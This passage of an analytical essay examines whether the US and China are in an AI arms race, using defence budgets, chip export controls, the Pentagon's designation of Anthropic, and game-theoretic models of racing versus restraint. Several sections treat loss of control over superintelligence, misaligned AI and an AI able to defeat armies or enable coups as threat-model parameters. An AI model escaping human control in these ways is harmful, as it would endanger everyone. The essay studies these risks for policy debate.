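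Spending on autonomous weapons will grow quickly in any case, because it starts from so little. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) describes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that took over a Biden-era programme for buying thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in 2026, and the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for it in 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) notes that this would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Only $1 billion of the request is in the ordinary budget, but that alone would more than quadruple the group's funding.

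### What is known about China

Chinese military writers speak of "intelligentized" warfare, in which armed forces build AI into their weapons, command and supply so they can sense and decide faster than the enemy. Beijing's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Scharre reported that some Chinese scholars have imagined a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions. American writers call much the same thing "hyperwar". Military thinkers on both sides expect speed to matter a great deal, and they can read each other's work.

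Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian industry, universities and the armed forces. It matters for dual-use AI because a foreign government can't assume that a model from a Chinese company will stay in civilian hands. Beijing can't assume this about American companies either, given what Hegseth demands of them in his memorandum.

China publishes no figure for military AI. Its official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Foreign analysts generally think the official budget leaves out a good deal of military spending, and AI spending could be growing rapidly within the official budget without changing the total much. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether China meets the growth test.

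More is known about civilian policy. In April 2026, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). He said they are not trying to reach AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but they have far less money to pursue it than the big US companies. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

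Beijing steers its companies with money and plans. Robotics and other "embodied AI" are a priority in the latest five-year plan and a main target of a $138 billion state venture fund, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis partly to policy and partly to constraint. A company that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to work on efficient models and robotics, even if it would do something else with more chips. It is therefore hard to tell whether China has chosen a different contest or lacks the means to compete in any other.

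Chan's evidence is strong against the idea that two governments are racing towards superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence against military competition. As the drones in Ukraine showed, some of the clearest battlefield gains come from small programs in cheap machines. A country that excels at putting AI into physical objects is well placed to make such weapons. Chan also told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence.

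### Chip controls, smuggling and China's response

The United States and China react to each other most clearly over computer chips. Training a large model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that print them, so the United States and its allies can put pressure on China by restricting supply. The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling the most advanced printing machines to China. In October 2022 and in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

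Restrictions on chipmaking machines matter as much as those on chips. Without ASML's best equipment, Chinese factories have to print the finest circuits on older machines in several passes, so more chips come out faulty and each working chip costs more.

China responded much as theorists of the security dilemma would predict. Chan described the controls as a shock that made Chinese leaders put self-sufficiency first along the whole supply chain, "not only in chip production". Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese chipmakers had nearly 41 per cent, about half of it Huawei's. Beijing had already announced large ambitions for its chip industry in 2014, so the controls sped up an existing effort. Chan concluded that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run and may strengthen Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

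Washington has since relaxed its limits on selling AI chips to China. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded Trump to drop a ban on selling China a less advanced chip. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American designs. Security experts and officials from Trump's first administration called the decision "a strategic misstep". Then, in December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second most powerful AI chip.

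This is hard to reconcile with the language of the Action Plan. A government that believed the winner would dominate the world would not normally sell its rival the second-best equipment. Supporters of the sales can reply that Chinese dependence and the revenue that American companies put into research are both advantages. But that reasoning suits a long commercial rivalry and makes little sense if the contest will be over in a few years.

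Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. Chan listed it among the likely reasons why Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind, along with efficient models, rented computing abroad and distillation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year. PBS News, in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), reported that Huang told senators on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. His statement is some evidence of smuggling because he had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the rules.

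### Washington and its own suppliers

The Pentagon buys frontier models rather than building them, and the companies that sell them have their own policies on how customers should use them. In his memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put a standard "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

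Anthropic did not agree to this. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restriction, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger the systems that rely on them.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case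 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Meanwhile the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, continued to use Anthropic's Mythos.

The government is right to worry that a contractor could object to a target in the middle of a war. But if speed wins, as Hegseth wrote, it is odd to shut out one of the strongest American developers. The department evidently also wants control over its suppliers, and will give up some speed to get it. The NSA's conduct suggests that the people who needed the model were less willing to give up speed for control.

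Officials also steer companies by lending to them. The 2027 request includes $20 billion to support loans from the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital to firms that make critical technology. That money is in the same $350 billion package as the AI money and is just as uncertain.

### The case that there is no race

The new budgets do not weaken Scharre's second argument, which is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. A state that modernizes its forces with such a technology is not automatically in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Including private investment makes the total vastly larger, but most of that money has nothing to do with arms. Scharre thought the situation was better described as a security dilemma than as an arms race, but he warned that the mere belief in a race could lead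 armed forces to skimp on testing. Five years later, Hegseth included testing in a list of possible blockers.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the competition is several contests rather than one: over the most advanced models, computing power, influence over the technology other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, yet China may still spread cheaper models more widely and put AI into more machines. Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers, each ahead in different areas.

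This is a good argument against expecting a winner, but it doesn't show that nobody is racing. Kahl calls the idea of a single finish line a myth. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre had earlier counted at least five races between the two countries, including one to bring AI into national security organizations.

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, also reject the idea that the race has a finish line, and add that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked and where to focus their effort. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Because a leader's advances help its rivals catch up, moving faster may not widen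 its lead. Arbel and Tokson grant that some leads do last. Those in stealth aircraft and ASML's chip-printing machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a research paper.

Competition over AI can be an arms race even without a finish line. The Soviet-American nuclear build-up had no finish line either, and Scharre uses it as a classic example of an arms race. Because knowledge about AI leaks, racing may be futile, but states can still keep racing for a long time.

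Chinese and Hong Kong writers have also objected to the metaphor. Babic and Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, call the term a misnomer in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Liang asked in the state magazine Beijing Review whether China and the United States could compete and cooperate without their rivalry turning into "domination or permanent confrontation" (*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, 2026). Beijing has an interest in rejecting the metaphor, since talk of a race helps Washington justify export controls. Yet within weeks another state publication, China Daily, was reporting the gap between Chinese and American models to the nearest percentage point.

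### Reaction, politics or lobbying?

By Wallace's definition, nobody can yet show that the United States and China are in an AI arms race, because growth in American spending depends on Congress and growth in Chinese spending can't be observed. There is better evidence that they are racing in the broader sense of speeding up or taking more risk because of a rival. China's drive to make its own chips is an expensive and sustained response to American policy. In his memorandum, Hegseth openly accepts less safety in exchange for speed against adversaries, although the memorandum also points to a domestic cause.

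There are other domestic causes. The $350 billion package includes $36 billion for barracks and other quality-of-life improvements for service members, and nearly $49 billion for critical minerals. Rogers said that any smaller version would have to address the shortfall in the defence budget left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. A 44 per cent increase would have met Wallace's figure for growth, but we could have learned little about AI from it.

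Politicians also use the race to argue for things they wanted anyway. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Lobbyists for a ten-year ban on state AI laws used the same argument, as Arbel and Tokson document. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* accuses the laboratories of invoking the Chinese threat to escape regulation. The accusation fits some of the evidence, but companies lobby for different things. Developers who want fewer rules have reason to make China sound dangerous, while Nvidia has reason to play down the danger because it wants to sell chips there. Trump has given both the developers and Nvidia much of what they asked for.

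This makes officials' words poor evidence of their situational awareness. Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). By autumn 2026 the White House was calling the subject of its talks with China "superintelligence". The vocabulary has become more dramatic, but Hegseth's memorandum mostly treats AI as excellent software that the department is too slow to install. It mentions imperfect alignment in half a sentence and does not discuss how bad the consequences might be.

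Budget choices are more revealing. The Pentagon put nearly all its new AI and drone funds in the reconciliation package, the one Congress was least likely to pass. Jules Hurst, then the acting budget chief, said reconciliation money is more flexible and suits technology that changes quickly. Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, told Air Force officials in April that he would put "priority needs" in the base budget or the supplemental request. Perhaps the Pentagon hoped that popular programmes would help the whole package pass. But if it were convinced that AI would soon decide the balance of power, it would probably have put more than $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's $54.6 billion in a request that Congress was more likely to approve.

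It is also hard to judge whether Chinese leaders expect superintelligence. Their effort to make their own chips shows that they regard dependence on America as dangerous, as anyone in their position would after the American export controls of 2022. It doesn't show that they expect superintelligence, and Chan's account of their priorities suggests that they don't.

Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race may set off a security dilemma and so make the race real. When Zhou Hongyi presented 360's response to Mythos and said that China could not wait, he was reacting to an American company's product, regardless of why the company had built it. But much of the speed comes from commercial competition rather than fear of a rival state. The four American companies spending $650 billion in 2026 are also competing with one another for customers, and they would continue to do so if China stopped.

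## When is racing a prisoner's dilemma?

Washington and Beijing may each have reasons to hurry without being in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation built a small model to find out when a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma.

In the model, two equally strong countries each choose between a baseline path and an accelerated one. They choose once, at the same time, and neither knows what the other has chosen. The accelerated path is faster because the country moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. It gets a payoff A, which covers the benefits of both developing AGI and putting it to use. The other gets B, the smaller benefit of adopting what its rival developed. (A and B are now payoffs rather than the names of the two states.)

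If both countries choose the same path, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the country on the baseline path comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the dangers of rushing to build AGI. Its makers might lose control of it, amateurs might use it to build weapons of mass destruction, or it might set off a conflict between great powers. None of these is certain, so c is easiest to think of as an average. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster in which each country would lose 30, c is 3.

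To get a country's expected payoff, multiply A and B by its chances of coming first and second, add the results, and subtract c if anyone has accelerated:

| | Rival on baseline path | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country on baseline path** | R = (A + B)/2 | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = (A + B)/2 − c |

Suppose first that the rival holds back. By accelerating, a country gains

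T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first bracket is how much accelerating raises a state's chance of winning, and the second is how much better it is to come first than second. Their product, g, is the expected gain from speed. Accelerating against a rival that holds back benefits the state only if g exceeds c.

Now suppose that the rival accelerates. The country pays c whatever it does, so c cancels out:

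P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = g.

This is always positive, so racing is the best reply to racing. R − P = c, so both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. If g is larger than c, the ranking is T, R, P, S, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the ranking is R, T, P, S, and it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Then g = 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the game changes when c passes 2:

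| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Race alone (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both race (P) | 5 | 3 |
| Restrain alone (S) | 3 | 1 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

The threshold also depends on how much haste helps. If x were 0.4, so that a careful country still won two times in five, g would drop to 0.8 and a cost of 1 would be enough to make the race an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues put "prisoner's dilemma" in their title, but they do not estimate these quantities for the United States and China, so we can't tell from the paper which of the two games those countries are playing.

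The model also can't show whether the race is inefficient, because it assumes that racing causes a loss. In deadlock, both countries prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Here that would require a negative c, meaning that AGI developed in a hurry would benefit everyone. The paper considers this case and dismisses it as implausible, which is reasonable for the dangers it addresses. But anyone who follows Oye's advice to suspect deadlock first would have to look elsewhere for evidence against it.

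### Where the largest losses lie

Each country's loss from mutual racing is R − P, which equals c. In a prisoner's dilemma, this loss is smaller than g. In the example, neither country can lose more than 2 of the 6 it would get from mutual restraint. If the loss were larger, the game would be an assurance game, where restraint is also stable.

This is a problem for the familiar argument that AGI may well destroy us, and that every government would therefore like to stop but none can because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if g is less than half of A − B, which means that they still expect more than B from racing each other. Each would rather race than be certain of coming second in a world where nobody hurried. If they expected ruin, they would be in an assurance game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay,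 finds a similar change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game with somewhat different payoffs.

A larger danger also makes restraint easier to sustain. With these payoffs, the earlier formula for trust implies that a country should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above g/c. If g = 2 and c = 3, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. If c rises to 10, it needs to be only more than 20 per cent sure. If c is below 2, the threshold is above 1, so no amount of trust is enough.

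This is little comfort, because the limit on losses in a prisoner's dilemma is g, which can be very large if a government dreads coming second. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Suppose they set B at −90 because they expect the loser to live under the winner's rule. With A = 10 and x = 0.25, g rises to 25. Mutual racing could then leave each country worse off by 20 and still be a prisoner's dilemma.

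The other reason is that governments decide based on the cost they expect, but their payoffs depend on the actual cost. If both believe that c is 1 when it is really 3, they will race, expecting payoffs of 5 each and getting 3. Restraint would have been stable if they had known the true value of c. Some of the worst losses could therefore fall on governments that sincerely believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hegseth's memorandum is about military AI rather than AGI, but its half-sentence on imperfect alignment suggests that his government puts c quite low.

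### Equal countries that see things the same way

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries face the same prizes, costs and chances. They acknowledge that one country might value first place more than the other, or be better able to push the risks onto others. Rivals may also differ in strength, which can lead one to race while the other prefers to pause.

They also assume that both governments have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, which looks doubtful for the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues, like Chan, see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing so far. But they share Arbel and Tokson's worry that talk of a race could start one.

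The model can show how strong that pressure would be. Suppose the United States sees the game as before, with A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1, so it accelerates whatever China does. Suppose also that China cares mainly about putting AI to use and thinks second place is worth 8. China's g is then 0.5, and its payoffs are R = 9, T = 8.5, P = 8 and S = 7.5. China likes mutual restraint best, but because the United States is racing, China gets 8 by racing and 7.5 by holding back, so it races too. Rendall and colleagues are right that one country's belief in a race can draw in the other, but here China gains only half a point by joining. If racing also took money from factories and hospitals, and China valued that money at more than half a point, it would stay out. Abraham and colleagues leave out such private costs. The earlier model of a temporary lead included them, so a short enough lead could make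 restraint dominant in that model but never in this one.

A country may also be unsure what its rival wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that each know their own eagerness to arm but not the other's. Nearly every possible government in the model likes mutual restraint best, and only a tiny share would arm whatever the rival did. If that share is 5 per cent, a government that needs to be more than 95 per cent sure that its rival will hold back will arm as well. If another 10 per cent of possible governments are that nervous, the chance of facing a rival that arms rises to 15 per cent. Governments that need to be more than 85 per cent sure then arm too, which raises the chance further and leads still less nervous governments to arm.

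Baliga and Sjöström proved that this contagion can make an arms race certain even when governments that always arm are extremely rare, provided each side is unsure enough about how inclined the other is to arm. The governments in their model are rational, whereas Jervis had attributed such spirals partly to leaders who do not understand them. So an assurance game can turn out as badly as a prisoner's dilemma when each side has doubts about the other.

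Talking can help here, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would arm whatever they heard. Baliga and Sjöström let the two governments exchange non-binding messages before they choose whether to arm. In the equilibrium they found, the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments send a friendly message, while those in the middle, which mostly want to do whatever the rival does, send an aggressive one. Every government would like its rival to stay unarmed, and an aggressive message makes the rival more likely to arm, but governments in the middle send it because it also settles what the rival will do. If governments that always arm are rare enough, the exchange cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

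Talks can still go wrong if the rival is one of the rare aggressive governments. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval agreement of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British fleet. Hitler did not intend to keep his treaties, but the British, who knew they could not easily judge his strength, thought an agreement with him was worth the risk.

### One certain winner

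Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country is bound to develop AGI first, and they leave the possibility that AGI never arrives to future work. In a second version of their model, the countries choose repeatedly and the date of AGI is uncertain, but it still arrives eventually. Suppose instead that AGI arrives with probability q, whichever paths the countries choose. The countries incur c only if AGI arrives, so every payoff in the table, including c, is multiplied by q, and the game stays the same. The chance that AGI never arrives would make a difference if racing also required a country to spend money in advance.

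The winner's gain over the loser, A − B, matters more. Rendall and colleagues write that at most one country could win a race to superintelligence, with no guarantee that it would be the United States. If the winner could dominate everyone else, B would be very low and the threshold very high. If the loser could copy the winner's system within months, B would be close to A, and even a mild shared danger would be enough for an assurance game. The argument over decisive strategic advantage therefore enters the model through A − B. Even if they agree on how dangerous AGI is, someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's account will tend to find a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who accepts Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's will tend to find an assurance game.

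Haste might not help. Abraham and colleagues mention that accelerated work could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the country that had hurried. If this made the careful country more likely to win, x would be above one half and g would be negative. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the other country did, and a government that believed this would not need a treaty to slow down.

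### A cost that nobody can avoid alone

The most important assumption is that both countries lose the full c if either one races. They lose it even when the careful country reaches AGI first with a safer system, which in the example happens a quarter of the time when its rival races. A country therefore gains no safety by being careful alone, so c cancels out of P − S and racing is the best reply to racing however large c is.

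*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches the same conclusion, that the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision if waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead assume that the danger depends on how careful the winner was, and find that pausing can then be the best response even to a rival that races.

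Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. It doesn't take much. Go back to the one-in-ten chance of a disaster that costs each country 30, and suppose that each accelerating country runs this risk separately. If one accelerates, the expected cost is 3, as before. If both do, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, and the expected cost is 5.7. The payoffs are now:

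| | Same cost for one racer or two | Separate risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Race alone (T) | 5 | 5 |
| Both race (P) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Restrain alone (S) | 1 | 1 |
| Best reply to racing | Race | Restrain |

The second racer adds 2.7 to the expected loss and gains only 2 from speed, so it does better to hold back, and restraint is now the dominant strategy. The original result would still hold if the disaster were small enough, because racing is the best reply to racing as long as the expected loss added by the second racer is less than g.

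Which version is more accurate depends on how likely each project is to cause a catastrophe. If one reckless laboratory is almost certain to cause one, a second adds little risk, and the assumption is a good one. If each hurried project has its own modest chance of going wrong, a government can make itself safer by slowing down, even if others don't. The model rules this out by assumption, so its finding that states always respond to racing by racing is much weaker than it looks.

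### Racing for relative power

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a prisoner's dilemma without a prize for coming first. They reason that governments in a geopolitical contest value relative capability above absolute safety, because defeat by a stronger rival is an immediate risk and the harm from misaligned AI lies in the future. They write a country's utility as

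U = m − ψm′,

where m is its own AI capability, m′ is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number that measures how much it minds the rival's capability. Work on alignment slows the growth of capability. Each country therefore cuts that work to the lowest level it can tolerate, and both end up with less alignment than would be best for the world.

The premise about relative power has a good deal of support. Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that states want to preserve their relative power, and expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for dominance. But this support doesn't settle whether the premise leads to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country reaches a capability of 10 if it is careful and 14 if it races. If ψ = 1, a country cares only about how far ahead it is. Each country then gets 10 − 10 = 0 if both are careful, and 14 − 14 = 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and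 its rival gets −4.

The two payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so this is a zero-sum game. Racing is the dominant strategy and both countries race, but neither is worse off than if both had held back. Any change that helps one country hurts the other, so no outcome is inefficient. Two governments that cared only about rank would have no reason to regret an arms race or to sign a treaty.

With ψ = 0.5, each country gets 5 from mutual restraint and 7 from mutual racing. Both prefer to race, a situation called deadlock, because each values its own extra capability more than it minds the rival's. The formula produces a prisoner's dilemma by itself only if ψ is above 1. With ψ = 1.5, mutual restraint gives −5 and mutual racing gives −7. Each government then fears its rival's capability more than it values its own, and a race leaves both less secure. Hacking tools could fit this case if they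 help attackers more than defenders.

For any other weight, the loss appears only when racing also costs something that both countries care about. The formula contains no term for safety, although Catalini and colleagues need one for their conclusion that the race is bad for the world. Adding the shared cost c from the RAND model supplies it:

| Weight on rival's capability (ψ) | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
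|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c below 4 | Never | c above 4 |
| 0.5 | c below 2 | c between 2 and 4 | c above 4 |
| 1 | Never | c below 4 | c above 4 |

Hurrying adds 4 to a country's own capability and leaves its rival's unchanged, so a country gains 4 − c by racing against a restrained rival, whatever ψ is. Rivalry therefore does not make racing more tempting in this formula. A country that pauses alone would lose just as much if ψ were zero, although Catalini and colleagues write that it loses relative security because ψ is positive. Rivalry matters when both countries race, because it cancels the benefits of racing but not the costs, as with Nicholson's railways.

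For racing to be a prisoner's dilemma, each country must also care about the harm a catastrophe would do to it, regardless of how its rival fares. A government that cared only about its rank would see no loss in a catastrophe that hurt both countries equally, though few governments are like that.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, reached a related conclusion about international politics in general. Concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states and is a good reason to treat their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. It matters much less if the game in absolute terms is not a prisoner's dilemma, or if there are more than two states. The table supports the point about absolute terms, because when c is above 4 the countries are in an assurance game however much each minds the other's capability.

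Rivalry does add a temptation to sabotage. A country that cares about relative power gains ψ for every point of the other side's capability it destroys, while one that doesn't care gains nothing. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma of this kind between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each country sabotages the other. Root then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create the conditions for cooperation.

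## What if the danger is large, or the rivals unequal?

Americans who want to race for superintelligence argue that its first owner would have decisive power over every other state. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the claim about decisive power for the sake of argument and conclude that it gives states a strong reason to hold back. They also assume that states understand what superintelligence could do and care more about survival than expansion.

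A superintelligence that could neutralize nuclear weapons would frighten any nuclear power that did not own it. A rival that saw one coming might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded, perhaps with hackers or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman think the rival would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see the project, or expected to win the race itself. But there is no reason to race a rival that doesn't understand the stakes, and the project's enormous data centres would be hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two states might go to war, each expecting to win.

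Owning the system would be dangerous too. A system that can defeat every army in the world can also defeat its owner's. A lead will be decisive only if capabilities jump too quickly for other states to copy them or attack, which leaves engineers little time to work out how to control the system. If they do control it, the few people in charge will have as much power over their own country as over its enemies. They could stage a coup, so a race meant to protect liberal democracy might end it.

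Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This table lists A's payoff first, as before. Katzke and Futerman list the column player's payoff first, so reading their table in the usual order makes restraint look like the dominant strategy, which isn't what they mean. By the earlier formula for trust, a state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. That fits their view that a treaty could work with quite imperfect inspections, but the numbers are only illustrative.

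### Does a dangerous race make restraint the best reply?

The dangers make mutual restraint (R) better than mutual racing (P), which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, R must also be better than racing alone (T). For a state that races alone, the danger of war remains and may grow, because a rival that is holding back can't hope to win the race. The danger of losing control should shrink, because a state with no competitor can take its time. The danger to democracy may not trouble the people who decide, since China's leaders don't govern a liberal democracy and a president who expects to control the system might welcome the extra power.

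An example in the same paper shows how the decision to build depends on the size of the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. The United States goes ahead because the second risk is larger and it regards being at China's mercy as no better than losing control.

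This government would hold back if it were certain that China would too, so it is in an assurance game. But it needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that China will hold back, compared with 11 per cent in the table. The trust it needs is 100 per cent minus the risk of building. If the threat of war raised that risk to 50 per cent, it would need to be only a little over 50 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so we can't tell from their argument whether rough inspections would be enough.

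Their argument also depends on governments wanting only to survive. A government that values dominance for its own sake may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

### A leader and a laggard

Katzke and Futerman's table treats the two states as equals, but Roussel and colleagues let one be ahead. Each state either races or pauses. A pause is a delay to improve safety, so someone still builds superintelligence even if both pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if coming second is just as good, to 1, if the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

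Each state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so a given lead matters less when uncertainty is high. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the two states are equal and σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

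For two equal states, the model's formulas give these results:

| | Both race | Assurance game | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| Greater uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

C is easier to understand as the maximum risk a government would take. When the winner takes everything, a government would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 1/(1 + C) to turn certain defeat into victory. In the base case, a government whose maximum is above 39 per cent races whatever its rival does, and one whose maximum is below 10 per cent always pauses. A government with a maximum between those two figures does best to copy its rival.

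Both changes to the base case favour a pause. If the winner's advantage is smaller, losing does a state less harm. If uncertainty is greater, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning only to 68 per cent, so it gains less by cutting corners.

If the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both followed the same policy, and C is 2 in the base case. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent, which the laggard thinks is worth the danger. The leader still pauses, because it keeps a 67 per cent chance of winning and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent.

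With a gap this wide, no value of C produces an assurance game. Both states pause if C is above 3.7, and both race if it is below about 1. Treaty inspections can reassure two equal states that would each like to pause, but they don't help with a laggard that wants to race even when it trusts the leader completely.

### What rivals know about each other

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the size of the gap. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) examined races in which the competitors may not know it. The competitors are development teams, which could belong to companies or states. Each team has an ability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe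 AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams.

In the Nash equilibrium for two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's ability is public, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader can see a rival close behind. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge in one column of the table and safer in the other. Extra teams usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster in the top left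 cell rises from 0 to 60 per cent.

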